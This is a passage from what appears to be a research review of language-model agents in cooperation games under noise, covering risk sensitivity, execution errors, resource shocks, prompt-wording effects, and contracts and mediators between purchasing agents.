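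| Model | Standard prompt, no risk | Standard prompt, risks of 0.1 and 0.9 combined | Goal stated, no risk | Goal stated, risk 0.1 | Goal stated, risk 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
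| Best equal contribution for the group | 0 | 0 at 0.1, 20 at 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

With the standard prompt, every model except Grok contributed about a fair share at every positive risk p. Their average contributions below and above p = 1/2 differed by at most 0.2 units. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half their games at a risk of 0.9 and in none at 0.1. When the risk is low, agents would do better if nobody contributed. At p = 0.1, each could then expect to keep 36 units, whereas an agent that contributes its share keeps 20.

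A player with a strong aversion to losing everything might still contribute when the risk is low, but that aversion cannot explain why four of the five models contributed when the risk was zero. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, contributed nothing at zero risk, but it contributed as much to avert a small risk as a large one.

The standard prompt was partly responsible. It used the word "must" about the group reaching the target and didn't specify the player's goal, so a model could reasonably have taken the target as an instruction. Neutral wording alone made little difference, but adding the sentence about the agent's own payoff nearly eliminated contributions at zero risk for Claude and Gemini and sharply reduced them for Qwen. Yet Claude and Gemini still contributed the same at a risk of 0.1 as at 0.9. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing a fair share at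 high risk.

Huynh and colleagues tried only one phrasing of the goal and never asked agents to maximise the group's payoff, so it is unclear whether the sentence worked by making the goal clear or by making it selfish. Pal and colleagues saw a comparable change when they added the instruction to maximise "your own number of points". Claude Sonnet 4, which had played Forgiver at every w, then defected almost all the time.

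Some models failed to weigh the risk even though they could do the arithmetic. In separate calls that had no effect on the game, Huynh and colleagues asked which plan gave the higher average payoff: paying 2 in every round and reaching the target, or paying nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions stayed almost the same. Qwen and Grok mostly answered that paying nothing was better, but contributed anyway. Correctly describing the incentives is therefore poor evidence that an agent will act on them.

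### What the models did respond to

The models responded more to other players' moves than to the stated risk. Huynh and colleagues paired one model with five scripted partners that always contributed the same amount. For every model except Grok, the partners' behaviour explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in contributions, while risk explained at most 5 per cent, including its interaction with the partners' behaviour. If the models had always made the most profitable choice, risk would have explained half of the variation.

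Although the models responded to their partners, they played perfectly in only 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, including some that copied the group's average. In all 186, the best plan happened to be contributing the fair share. When partners never contributed, some early contributions from the model are understandable, since it didn't know the partners were scripted and may have been testing them. But after six or seven rounds, even maximum contributions from all six players could no longer have filled the pool. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna then almost stopped contributing, while Qwen and Grok contributed another 12 and 11 units on average. The prompt did not show the running total, so they may have miscounted.

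Qwen also reacted to the end of the game, usually paying 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. This hurt all the players, since their groups reached the target in only 2 per cent of games. Suppose that all six players have paid 18 units and the other five are about to pay 2 more. At p = 0.9, the sixth keeps 20 units by paying but can expect only 2.2 by refusing. Although defecting in the last round is the right move in a prisoner's dilemma, here it loses the player most of its expected payoff. Qwen skipped the payment as often when the group needed it as when it did not, so it seems to have responded to the round number rather than the amount in the pool.

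One such agent can make an otherwise reliable group fail. Six Gemini agents always reached the target, but five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because an exact equal split leaves no surplus to cover a missing payment. Groups of Claude or Grok agents overpaid, which is wasteful when every agent pays its share, but meant they could absorb the missing payment.

### Robustness and insensitivity

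An agent that contributes the same amount whatever happens will look robust, because its measured fragility is zero. But it will also keep contributing when there is nothing to protect, when the outcome is already settled, and when a partner is exploiting it.

A robust agent keeps cooperating through noise that leaves the reason for cooperating intact, and stops when that reason is gone, so a test needs both kinds of change. For the two purchasing agents, an experimenter could randomise the value of a stockpile but reveal it only after they order, which should not affect risk-neutral agents. In another condition, the prompt could announce that the arrangement will end this month, which should make them stop cooperating. An agent that cooperates in both conditions is insensitive, and one that defects in both is either fragile or never cooperated in the first place.

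Ignoring changes in payoffs may still benefit the agents' owners. When the value of a stockpile varied between 4.3 and 5.7, two agents that calculated their incentives stopped cooperating unless they could take turns. Two agents with a fixed habit of restraint would ignore the variation and earn 3 points a month instead of about 1. Their owners benefit as long as both agents have this habit and neither meets a partner that calculates its incentives.

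The success of a fixed strategy therefore depends on the other players. Pal and colleagues ran 15 tournaments among the strategies of their five models. Claude's strategies won 12, mostly with a Forgiver that never changed, but most of its opponents were cooperative too. GPT-4o mini's agents cooperated just as steadily and went extinct when their opponents included Gemini agents that had stopped cooperating.

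An owner that replaces low-earning agents with copies of high-earning ones may also remove a useful habit. Huynh and colleagues simulated this with the payoffs from their games. When the population was a single group, selection favoured Qwen, because the agent that contributes least in a group earns more than the others. With selection, groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time at a risk of 0.9, compared with 76 per cent when the model was chosen at random. In a randomly mixed population of 30, selection favoured Gemini, which contributed exactly its fair share, at moderate and high risk.

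None of these experiments tests continuation noise, because δ stays fixed within each match. A model that ignores a fixed δ might also ignore a fluctuating one, and then the noise could not disrupt its cooperation through incentives. But a drop in δ from 0.75 to 0.35 between two rounds is easier to notice than a constant in the instructions, and models that reacted to the mere mention of an ending might react to such a drop too.

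## What happens to language-model agents when moves go wrong or resources suffer shocks?

The models in Huynh and colleagues' experiments reacted far more to their partners' moves than to the stated risk. A model can overlook a probability that appears once in its instructions, but a faulty order or a reduced stock changes the history it responds to. Noise that alters moves or stocks should therefore affect agents more than noise in the odds.

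### Strategies that meet execution errors

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma instead of choosing one move at a time. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies with each of three prompts. The default prompt explained the game and asked for a strategy. The Refine prompt also made the model criticise and rewrite its answer. The Prose prompt described a situation such as a trade negotiation, using no game-theory terms, and the model then adapted its plan to the game. GPT-4o turned every strategy into Python code.

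The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds with the standard payoffs. In the noisy version, the software reversed each player's move with 10 per cent probability, so at least one move was reversed in 19 per cent of rounds.

With the default prompt and no errors, two cooperative strategies written by the same model each earned about 3 points a round. With errors, GPT-4o's strategies averaged 2.62 and Claude's 2.07. Two agents that always tried to cooperate would earn 2.89 at this error rate, so most of the loss came from how the strategies reacted to errors. Claude's cooperative strategies scored below the 2.25 average of two players who toss a coin for every move. At most about 42 per cent of rounds between Claude's strategies can have ended in mutual defection, because the errors alone make the two players' moves differ in at least 18 per cent of rounds. Willis and colleagues infer a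 higher share, about half.

Claude's strategies often compared their own running total with the opponent's, while GPT-4o's did not. This may explain part of the difference, since one accidental defection puts a player five points ahead, and an opponent that defects when behind would then retaliate. Claude did much better with the Prose prompt, where errors lowered the payoff of two cooperative strategies only from 2.64 to 2.51. Willis and colleagues suggest that a realistic story helped the model write strategies that allow for accidental hostility. They do not state whether the models were told about the errors before writing the strategies. If not, the models had as little reason to build in forgiveness as the entrants to Axelrod's tournament.

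Willis and colleagues then tested which strategies would spread if successful agents replaced unsuccessful ones. They started with four aggressive, four cooperative and four neutral agents, each of which drew a new strategy of its own type for every match. After all the agents played one another, the software replaced a random agent with a copy of another, and agents with higher total payoffs were more likely to be copied. This continued until only one type was left. If all three types earned the same, each would be the last one left a third of the time.

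Errors reduce cooperative agents' advantage over aggressive ones. Based on the payoffs of Claude's default strategies, a cooperative agent in the starting population earns 65 per cent more than an aggressive one when there are no errors, but only 24 per cent more when there are. The aggressive agent's payoff barely changes, because it had little cooperation to lose. In the simulations, errors raised the share of populations that became entirely aggressive from 4 to 15 per cent. Willis and colleagues suggest that such increases also occur because aggressive strategies can exploit others more safely when a defection might be an accident.

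### Are newer models more robust to errors?

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and ran 500 simulations per condition instead of 100. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often populations became entirely cooperative when errors were added. The last column, calculated from the published results, shows how much more often they became entirely aggressive. The bottom two rows come from the 2025 experiment.

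| Model | Default | Prose | Refine | Average loss of cooperative outcomes | Average rise in aggressive outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 12 | −1 | 6 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 19 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 14 | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 7 | 11 | 28 | 15 | 17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12 | 9 | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | −3 | 10 | 6 | 7 |

Averaged over all three prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the smallest loss of cooperative outcomes of the new models, and GPT-5.4 Mini has one of the largest. The difference between them comes entirely from the Refine prompt. Over the other two prompts, Claude loses slightly more than GPT-5.4 Mini (about 10 points against 9).

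The Refine results depend heavily on how often each model's cooperative agents took over without errors. Claude's refined aggressive strategies earned almost as much as its cooperative ones even without errors, so cooperative agents took over in only 39 per cent of populations. This was close to the one third expected by chance, so there was little advantage for errors to remove. GPT-5.4 Mini's refined cooperative strategies took over in 70 per cent of populations without errors and 42 per cent with them. This was the largest fall, but 42 per cent was still the second-highest share among the twelve combinations of new model and prompt.

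Cooperative outcomes can also become less common without agents cooperating less. With the default prompt, neutral strategies cooperated with each other in at least 88 per cent of error-free rounds, so a population that becomes neutral instead of cooperative may behave much the same. The rise in aggressive outcomes is a better measure of harm, and it is almost the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. Aggressive outcomes became more common for every new model with every prompt.

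Errors mattered even more when eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive. With Claude Sonnet 4.6's default strategies, only 12 per cent of populations became entirely aggressive when there were no errors, compared with 60 per cent when there were. If chance alone decided the outcome, 67 per cent would, so errors removed most of the advantage of cooperating but did not make aggression the better strategy.

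Zúñiga Bolívar is cautious about claiming that newer models are more robust. Claude's average loss fell from 13 points in the older model to 6 in the newer one, but the older model's figure probably rests on 100 simulations per condition, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.4). Aggressive outcomes also rose by 17 points for the newer Claude, compared with 12 for the older one, which suggests that the newer model is less robust.

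Another source of uncertainty is that each model wrote only one set of 75 strategies per prompt, and all 500 simulations drew on that set. The simulations show accurately how those strategies fare against each other, but a second set from the same model might fare differently, which more simulations cannot resolve. Each provider's own model also translated its strategies into code, so some differences between providers could come from the programming rather than the strategies.

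Both experiments tested code that a model had written in advance. An agent that chose each move during play could consider whether an odd order was a mistake, as many people did in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment, but these results don't show whether it would.

### Random losses in a shared orchard

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues compared people with GPT-4 agents in an orchard where apples disappeared at random and a program harvested without restraint throughout. A tree stopped producing once someone took its last apple. Each GPT-4 agent received a written description of its surroundings. In some groups, people could speak to one another, or agents could send messages of up to 50 words.

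People had higher resilience scores than the agents, and their scores stayed high as losses became heavier and more frequent, whether or not they could communicate. The scores of agents that could not communicate fell sharply. Communication helped the agents through moderate losses, but their scores still dropped when losses were both heavy and frequent.

The agents had usually stripped the orchard of apples by the end, while people tended to leave the last apples on the trees. In a version four times as long with slower regrowth, people kept about 60 per cent of the trees, and groups that could talk scored above 0.79 in all nine scenarios. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues did not test agents in the longer version because the agents had consistently used up the apples in the shorter one.

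Given the shared baseline, the gap between people and agents partly reflects poor harvesting. The fall in the agents' scores as losses increased is therefore better evidence of fragility. But every group played the nine scenarios in the same order, from mildest to harshest, and after each one the agents answered 20 questions and stored lessons. The decline might have been caused by heavier losses or by bad lessons the agents drew from earlier scenarios, for example that apples left on a tree will vanish.

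The experiment also can't separate the effects of the random losses from those of the over-harvesting program, which was present in all nine scenarios. The two probably made each other worse. Over-harvesting leaves fewer apples on each tree, which makes the same random loss much more likely to destroy it. If each apple disappears with probability 0.7, a tree with ten apples has a 3 per cent chance of losing them all, compared with 49 per cent for a tree with two. To separate the effects, an experimenter would need groups that faced only the program, only the random losses, both or neither, with the scenarios in random order.

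It is also unclear which problem communication helped with. Most messages shared information about the orchard, and few proposed or confirmed an agreement. Apples were slightly less evenly distributed in groups that communicated. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues think this was because players kept the program away from the trees. If so, communication may have helped the agents contain an over-harvester more than it helped them recover from random losses.

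### A fishery that shrinks on a fixed path

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) studied a lake whose capacity declines in a set way instead of at random. Five agents, all copies of one model, fish for up to twelve rounds. The fish left after each round double in number, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs seven fish a round and drops out for good if its catch and savings fall short.

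The lake always starts with a capacity of 100, which either stays constant or falls by up to 15 a round until it reaches 65 or 56. If capacity stays constant, the agents can catch half the fish in a full lake each round without reducing the stock. The table covers eight models, with five runs each, in games where the agents could talk but could not pass laws.

| Final capacity | Sustainable catch per round (five agents need 35) | Lasted twelve rounds and nobody starved | At least one agent left after twelve rounds |
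|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 72.5% |
| 65 | 32.5 | 5% | 20% |
| 56 | 28 | 0% | 20% |

All five agents can survive a fall in the lake's capacity to 65 if they save some of the early surplus, but they cannot all survive a fall to 56 on fishing alone. Allowing agents to pass laws raised the success rate in the stable lake to 75 per cent but made little difference in the shrinking ones.

These failures don't all show a lack of cooperation. In the stable lake, GPT-5.4 Mini's groups caught exactly 70 per cent of the sustainable maximum in every run, which is what five agents catch if each takes the seven fish it needs, and nobody starved. When capacity fell to 65, every run ended after eight rounds, and when it fell to 56, every run ended after seven. The agents seem to have kept taking seven fish each. That would produce roughly these results, because their total catch of 35 would exceed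 what the smaller lake could replace. Their catches also stayed nearly equal, so there is little sign that some agents took advantage of others.

Mistral Large 3's groups had the opposite problem. In the stable lake they never overfished, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents survived. The average was the same when capacity fell to 65. These groups were perfectly robust as measured by the change in survivors, but only because most of their members starved even in good conditions.

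The agents in Rehm's experiment probably didn't know the fixed path along which the lake's capacity would decline, so they couldn't predict it. The prompt for proposing laws let agents refer to the lake's current capacity but gave no schedule, and its description of the game still said that the lake held 100 tons. Models were told how capacity would fall only in a separate test, where they voted on a prepared law.

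Knowing in advance how the lake's capacity would change would have helped the agents. Suppose the lake holds 100 fish now but will hold only 85 next round. The agents can catch 57.5 fish instead of 50, because the remaining 42.5 will double to 85, the most the lake can then hold. Agents that expected capacity to stay at 100 would leave 50 fish in the lake and miss the chance to catch the other 7.5 and save them for later.

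### Does random change do more harm?

Comparing the orchard with the fishery doesn't isolate the effect of random versus predictable change, because the two differ in too many other ways.

| | Orchard | Fishery |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4 | Eight newer models |
| Change | Sudden losses that can regrow | Lasting fall in capacity |
| Other disturbance | Over-harvesting program in every scenario | None |
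| Can restraint save the group? | People managed to keep most trees | Not without savings |
| Measure | Resilience score against a shared baseline | Starvation and survival |

If the orchard agents coped better or worse than the fishing agents, any of these differences could be the reason. The fishing agents also probably didn't know what was coming, so even an otherwise matched comparison would be between two kinds of surprise.

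Neither experiment, nor any of those on execution errors, gives the same agents both a random and a predictable version of one change. In the fishery, a fairly simple test would be to draw a random series of capacities, show it in advance to half the groups and hide it from the others. Both halves would face the same losses in the same order, so only their knowledge would differ. For execution errors, the software could reverse the same moves in two sets of matches but announce the schedule to both agents in only one set. Agents that knew the schedule would have no reason to retaliate for those moves.

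### When a change of wording looks like noise

Any such test must also account for the models' sensitivity to how the prompt is written. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. They described each agent as a strategic player who wanted the highest payoff, and changed only the layout of that description. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 per cent of moves when the description was a plain paragraph and in 23.0 per cent when it was a bulleted list.

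They also varied whether the prompt framed the game in neutral, moral or risk-related terms, and whether it presented past moves as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the player's description | 75 | 78 | 36 | 8 |
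| Framing of the game | 19 | 3 | 9 (not significant) | 9 |
| Format of past moves | 6 | 3 (not significant) | 14 (not significant) | 1 (not significant) |

The format of past moves mattered much less than the layout of the description and had a statistically clear effect only on GPT-5.2. Each version had 30 runs, so a moderate effect on Gemini could have gone undetected.

Such differences can grow when two models interact. When GPT-5.2 played four scripted opponents, changing its description from a paragraph to a list altered its cooperation rate by 27 points on average, compared with 75 points when it played a copy of itself. The effect also grew by 46 points for Claude and 29 for Gemini, but shrank by 9 for DeepSeek.

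For example, suppose a change of layout lowers each agent's chance of cooperating in the opening round from 95 to 70 per cent, and both agents play grim trigger after that. The chance that both open with cooperation, and so keep cooperating, falls from 90 to 49 per cent, so a 25-point drop for each agent becomes a 41-point drop for the pair. Forgiving agents would recover from a bad opening, which would shrink the difference between layouts. Part of the measured enlargement may also come from the choice of scripted opponents, because one of them always defected and most strategic players would stop cooperating with it whatever the layout.

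Earlier in the year, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar gap of 76 points for GPT-5.2 in the same kind of game. Against an opponent that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned two points more per round when the game was described in a table than when it was described in a paragraph, which is the difference between exploiting the opponent in every round and never exploiting it.

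The details that matter can change from one experiment to the next. Both papers also simulated a social network. In the earlier paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents more posts strengthened echo chambers, while changing how often the agents were active had no significant effect. In the later paper, how often the agents were active mattered, but the number of posts they were shown did not.

Models' votes are just as easy to sway. Rehm asked models to vote on a law that would remove them from a fishery that could not feed all five agents. They accepted their own removal 34 per cent of the time with no further guidance, 91 per cent after a note about duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent after a note about self-interest. The note about duty also endorsed removals and promised that sacrifice would be rewarded, so it changed more than the wording of the choice. But a designer could easily add a line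 about teamwork to a purchasing agent's instructions without expecting it to change how the agent responds to a shortage.

This sensitivity can be mistaken for an effect of noise, because adding noise often means changing the prompt. An experimenter might add a sentence saying that some orders go wrong, give the error rate, or mark the reversed moves in the history. If cooperation then falls, the new text may be the cause. Reframing the game changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points, which is more than many researchers would expect from the noise itself.

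More runs with the same prompts won't solve this. Suppose that cooperation varies across equally reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points. If one noisy prompt is compared with one separately worded noise-free prompt, the difference between them has a standard error of about 14 points from wording alone. With ten wordings in each condition, that error falls to about 4.5 points. Using the same ten wordings in both conditions would reduce it further, because much of their effect would cancel out.

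A control group could read the warning about errors while the software carried out every move correctly. This would work like the lotteries in Bereby-Meyer and Roth's experiment that had no effect on pay. If cooperation fell as much in the control group as in the group with real errors, the warning would be the likely cause. The experimenter could also raise the error rate, changing only that figure in the warning, and see whether cooperation falls further.

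The experiments with written strategies largely avoid this problem if the same code played with and without errors, as the description of the newer experiment implies. In that case, the prompt's wording could not create a false effect of noise, but it could change the size of a real one. GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies lost 7 points because of errors with one prompt and 28 with another.

A developer would also need to test the two agents that will trade with each other, because testing one against a scripted partner is not enough. Two copies of GPT-5.2 enlarged the effect of a new layout, while two copies of DeepSeek reduced it. Similarly, two purchasing agents might turn a single faulty order into a long series of retaliations or settle it within a month.

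## Which agreements and institutions hold up under noise?

Forgiving strategies limit the damage after a faulty order, but the two firms could also change the game their agents play. They could agree on compensation, let a third party place both orders, or share information about shortages. Such arrangements can help even if the agents judge noise badly.

### Four institutions compared without noise

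Tewolde and colleagues compared four institutions in four dilemmas. Two of the dilemmas were the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public-goods game with a multiplier of 1.5. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but the seller who named it gains another 2 and the other loses 2, so each wants to undercut the other by one step. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over money while a second player decides whether to share the returns. Each earns 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does, but the second player can take 20 by keeping everything.

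The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. With repetition, the same agents played each other again. With reputation, partners changed every round, and each agent saw what its new partner had done in its last three rounds. A fuller version also showed what that partner's earlier partners had done. The prompts described a random ending, but the software always ran 15 rounds and gave later rounds less weight.

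The other two institutions applied to a single round. A mediator is a program that makes the move for any agent that delegates to it. Its plan is public in advance and depends on how many agents delegate. A contract sets a payment between the players for each move and takes effect only if everyone signs. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts, then voted on them.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The scores for single games are calculated from the published payoffs. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which models that earned more made up a growing share of the population.

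| Institution | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
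| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best on average, but their lead over mediators comes almost entirely from the public-goods game. Each combination of models ran only three times, so small differences mean little. Repetition did best in the trust game, and after selection it did nearly as well as contracts and mediators overall. The advantage of contracts and mediators is therefore largest in mixed populations, where some agents play badly.

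A contract can also produce cooperation while moving much of the gain from one owner to another, which an average across all agents does not show. In the public-goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Both averages varied widely between runs.

Repetition worked much worse when partners changed, even though the agents could see each new partner's record. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history, and they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had just defected. They cooperated even less when shown more of the record. In the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when the prompt gave a lower chance of another round, although a lower chance should weaken the incentive to cooperate.

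### What would noise change?

None of these conditions included noise. Payoffs were fixed, and agents saw the moves that were played. An agent could state a probability for each move and let the software draw one, so a partner might see a defection to which the agent had given a low probability. But moves were random only when the agent chose to randomise, as GPT-4o sometimes did to stay unpredictable. Any ranking of the four institutions under noise is therefore an inference from how they work.

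Repetition supports cooperation through the prospect of future rounds, so swings in T or δ can remove the reason to cooperate, and an error can start a cycle of retaliation. Reputation has the same weaknesses and also spreads the damage to other agents. If an error turns one agent's order to cooperate into a defection, its next partners see the defection and punish it, and each punishment then appears as a defection in the punisher's own record.

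In theory, a fuller record would solve this by showing which defections were justified. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under such a rule, but in their proof an agent that defects without justification permanently loses its good reputation. If 1 per cent of moves went wrong, each agent would lose its reputation after about 100 rounds on average. A rule for a noisy setting would have to let agents regain a good reputation, as contrite tit-for-tat does.

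Mediators and contracts work even if there is no next month, so a change in δ leaves the reason to cooperate intact. A mediator can also work when T varies. Suppose it orders only what each firm needs if both agents delegate, and stockpiles for an agent that delegates alone. If one agent delegates and the other refuses and stockpiles, both firms end up stockpiling, and the agent that refused earns P = 1 rather than the R = 3 it would have earned by delegating. It can never earn T against a delegating partner, so it doesn't matter whether T is 4.3 or 5.7.

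Errors also do less lasting harm, as long as the agents don't add retaliation of their own. At the standard payoffs, a pair under a contract loses 1 point from a faulty order, because they earn 5 and 0 instead of 3 each, and neither has a reason to defect the next month. Even under contrite tit-for-tat, an error loses the pair 2 points. The loss can be larger with a mediator. If an agent's instruction to delegate gets lost and its own software stockpiles by mistake, the mediator stockpiles for the other agent, and the pair loses 4 points that month.

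The agents still have to use the institution properly, and GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to mediators. GPT-4o averaged only 0.24 with them. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 per cent of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate, but the rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games. A group needs only one good proposal if its members recognise it. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

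### A contract that follows the shortage

Suppose again that T is 4.3 in an ordinary month and 5.7 in a shortage month, and that both agents know which kind of month it is before they order. They sign a contract under which an agent that stockpiles alone pays the other. The table shows how much an agent gains by stockpiling alone instead of showing restraint.

| Payment by a lone stockpiler | Ordinary month | Shortage month |
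|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 in ordinary months, 2.7 in shortage months | 0 | 0 |
| 2 in every month | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2.7 in every month | −1.4 | 0 |

The payment that follows the shortage removes the gain from stockpiling in both kinds of month, and a slightly larger payment would make restraint strictly better. The payment also protects an agent whose partner stockpiles. That agent receives 1.3 or 2.7 if it shows restraint, compared with 1 if it stockpiles too. Restraint is then at least as good as stockpiling whatever the partner does, so the agents don't need to trust each other.

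A flat payment of 2 equals the average gain but fails in shortage months. The result is milder than a return to mutual defection, because an agent that expects its partner to stockpile still does better by holding back and collecting the 2 points. The partner would then earn 3.7. Each agent would prefer to be the one that stockpiles, but if both try, each earns 1.

The flat payment of 2 would be enough if the agents learned T only after ordering, since they would then expect to gain 2 on average by defecting. It could also work alongside the threat of ending the arrangement. At δ = 0.55, unbroken future cooperation is worth 2.44 points, 0.26 less than the gain from defecting in a shortage. If a defection ended both the contract and all later cooperation, a payment of 0.26 in shortage months would sustain restraint throughout. But a single faulty order would end the arrangement for good.

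A flat payment of 2.7 works in both kinds of month and doesn't require anyone to verify a shortage. But it fails in a shortage worse than the firms foresaw, and it penalises mistakes in ordinary months more than necessary. Without noise, nobody pays an oversized penalty, so agents have little reason to keep it small. Under one contract in the prompts that Tewolde and colleagues print, a cooperator receives 18 points and a defector loses 3. In a two-player game, one faulty order under that contract would leave the agent 21 points worse off.

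### What the contract needs to observe

To enforce the payment, someone has to know which firm stockpiled. The size of an order doesn't show this, because a large order may reflect a real need. The supplier's monthly stock report wouldn't show it either, because it reports that stock is low but not which firm took it. Punishing both firms isn't possible, because the payment goes from one to the other.

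If the payment depends on whether there was a shortage that month, someone also has to establish whether there was one. A firm that stockpiled would save 1.4 points by claiming that the month was ordinary, so the contract should rely on a notice from the supplier instead of the firms' own reports. The firms also need to pay a deposit before ordering. Otherwise a firm could stockpile and then leave without paying, and a random exit would undermine the contract.

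Records can be wrong even when they name a firm. Let φ be the chance that the record shows stockpiling by a firm that showed restraint, and φ′ the chance that it shows stockpiling by a firm that did stockpile. Each firm recorded as stockpiling pays t to the other. Stockpiling then raises a firm's expected payment by (φ′ − φ)t, so restraint pays when

t ≥ (T − R)/(φ′ − φ).

If the record is right 95 per cent of the time, the required payment rises from 1.3 to 1.44 in ordinary months and from 2.7 to 3 in shortage months.

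In a shortage month, a firm that showed restraint then loses 3 points by mistake 5 per cent of the time, or 0.15 points on average. It gains the same amount on average from mistakes about its partner, so two equally careful firms still earn 3 points each. A false alarm only moves points from one firm to the other, which is a large advantage over the price wars in Green and Porter's model.

That advantage disappears if an agent treats a wrongful charge as betrayal and refuses to sign the next contract. A firm is paid whenever the log records a defection by its partner, even falsely, so neither firm should keep the log. A firm whose orders are harder to interpret will keep paying for defections it didn't commit, so it needs a way to appeal.

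Records, deposits and appeals cost money, whereas the software in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment enforced every contract for free. When the shortage swings would otherwise end all cooperation, each firm earns 1 point a month without the contract and 3 with it, so the contract is worth up to 2 points a month to each firm. But if the agents could take turns stockpiling in shortage months, each firm would average about 2.9 points a month without a contract, and enforcement would be worth paying for only if it cost each firm less than about 0.1 points a month.

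### Announcements, promises and shared reserves

Messages are simpler than contracts, but Tewolde and colleagues point out that non-binding messages cannot resolve a one-off dilemma, because defecting still earns more whatever the agents have said. Messages can help when agents already have a reason to cooperate but might misread each other.

The supplier, for example, could announce surcharges in advance, because these lower every payoff equally, but withhold news of a shortage until both firms have ordered. The agents would then have the explanation before judging each other but could not exploit it. Withholding the news is a drawback if the firms need it to plan production.

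An agent can also announce that its order was a mistake. A deliberate defector could say the same, so a partner that always accepts this excuse encourages more defections. Giving the partner points makes the message credible. After a lone defection at the standard payoffs, the defector has 5 points and its partner has none. If the defector gives its partner 3, the partner is no worse off than under mutual cooperation and the defector keeps 2. Nobody has to determine whether the order was really a mistake, because a deliberate defector would also end up with less than the 3 it could have earned by cooperating.

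Promises are more useful when a partner can check them. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* (2026) tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, in a game where a group must contribute for some time before it receives any return. Precise numeric commitments made cooperation substantially more frequent and more stable, while vague slogans helped only a little. Qwen, chosen as the stronger reasoner, tended to free-ride and its groups stalled, while Llama's groups reached the profitable stage. External incentives could fail while resources were scarce, so contracts that take payments from firms during a shortage may also fail.

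If one of the purchasing agents promises to order 40 units, its partner can check the order against that number, which it couldn't do with a promise to be considerate. Under noise, the promised number could depend on the supplier's notice, for instance 40 units in an ordinary month and 30 in a shortage, so that a cut in orders doesn't look like a broken promise. But a number alone doesn't give anyone a reason to keep a promise. Most students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment broke their numeric pledges when the threshold was uncertain.

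The firms could also reduce the damage from shocks by pooling their stock. Suppose each firm needs one load of parts a month and receives either half a load or one and a half, with equal chances and independently of the other firm. Without a reserve, each firm's production stops in half of all months. If they share deliveries, production stops only when both receive half a load, which happens in a quarter of months.

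A shared reserve also makes a private stockpile less valuable. If it lowered T in shortage months from 5.7 to below 5.44, the agents at δ = 0.55 could cooperate every month without a contract. But pooling doesn't help when the supplier fails both firms at once. It also creates a new dilemma, because each firm would like to draw on the pool while hiding its own surplus. To prevent this, the firms would have to see each other's deliveries.

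### When messages are corrupted

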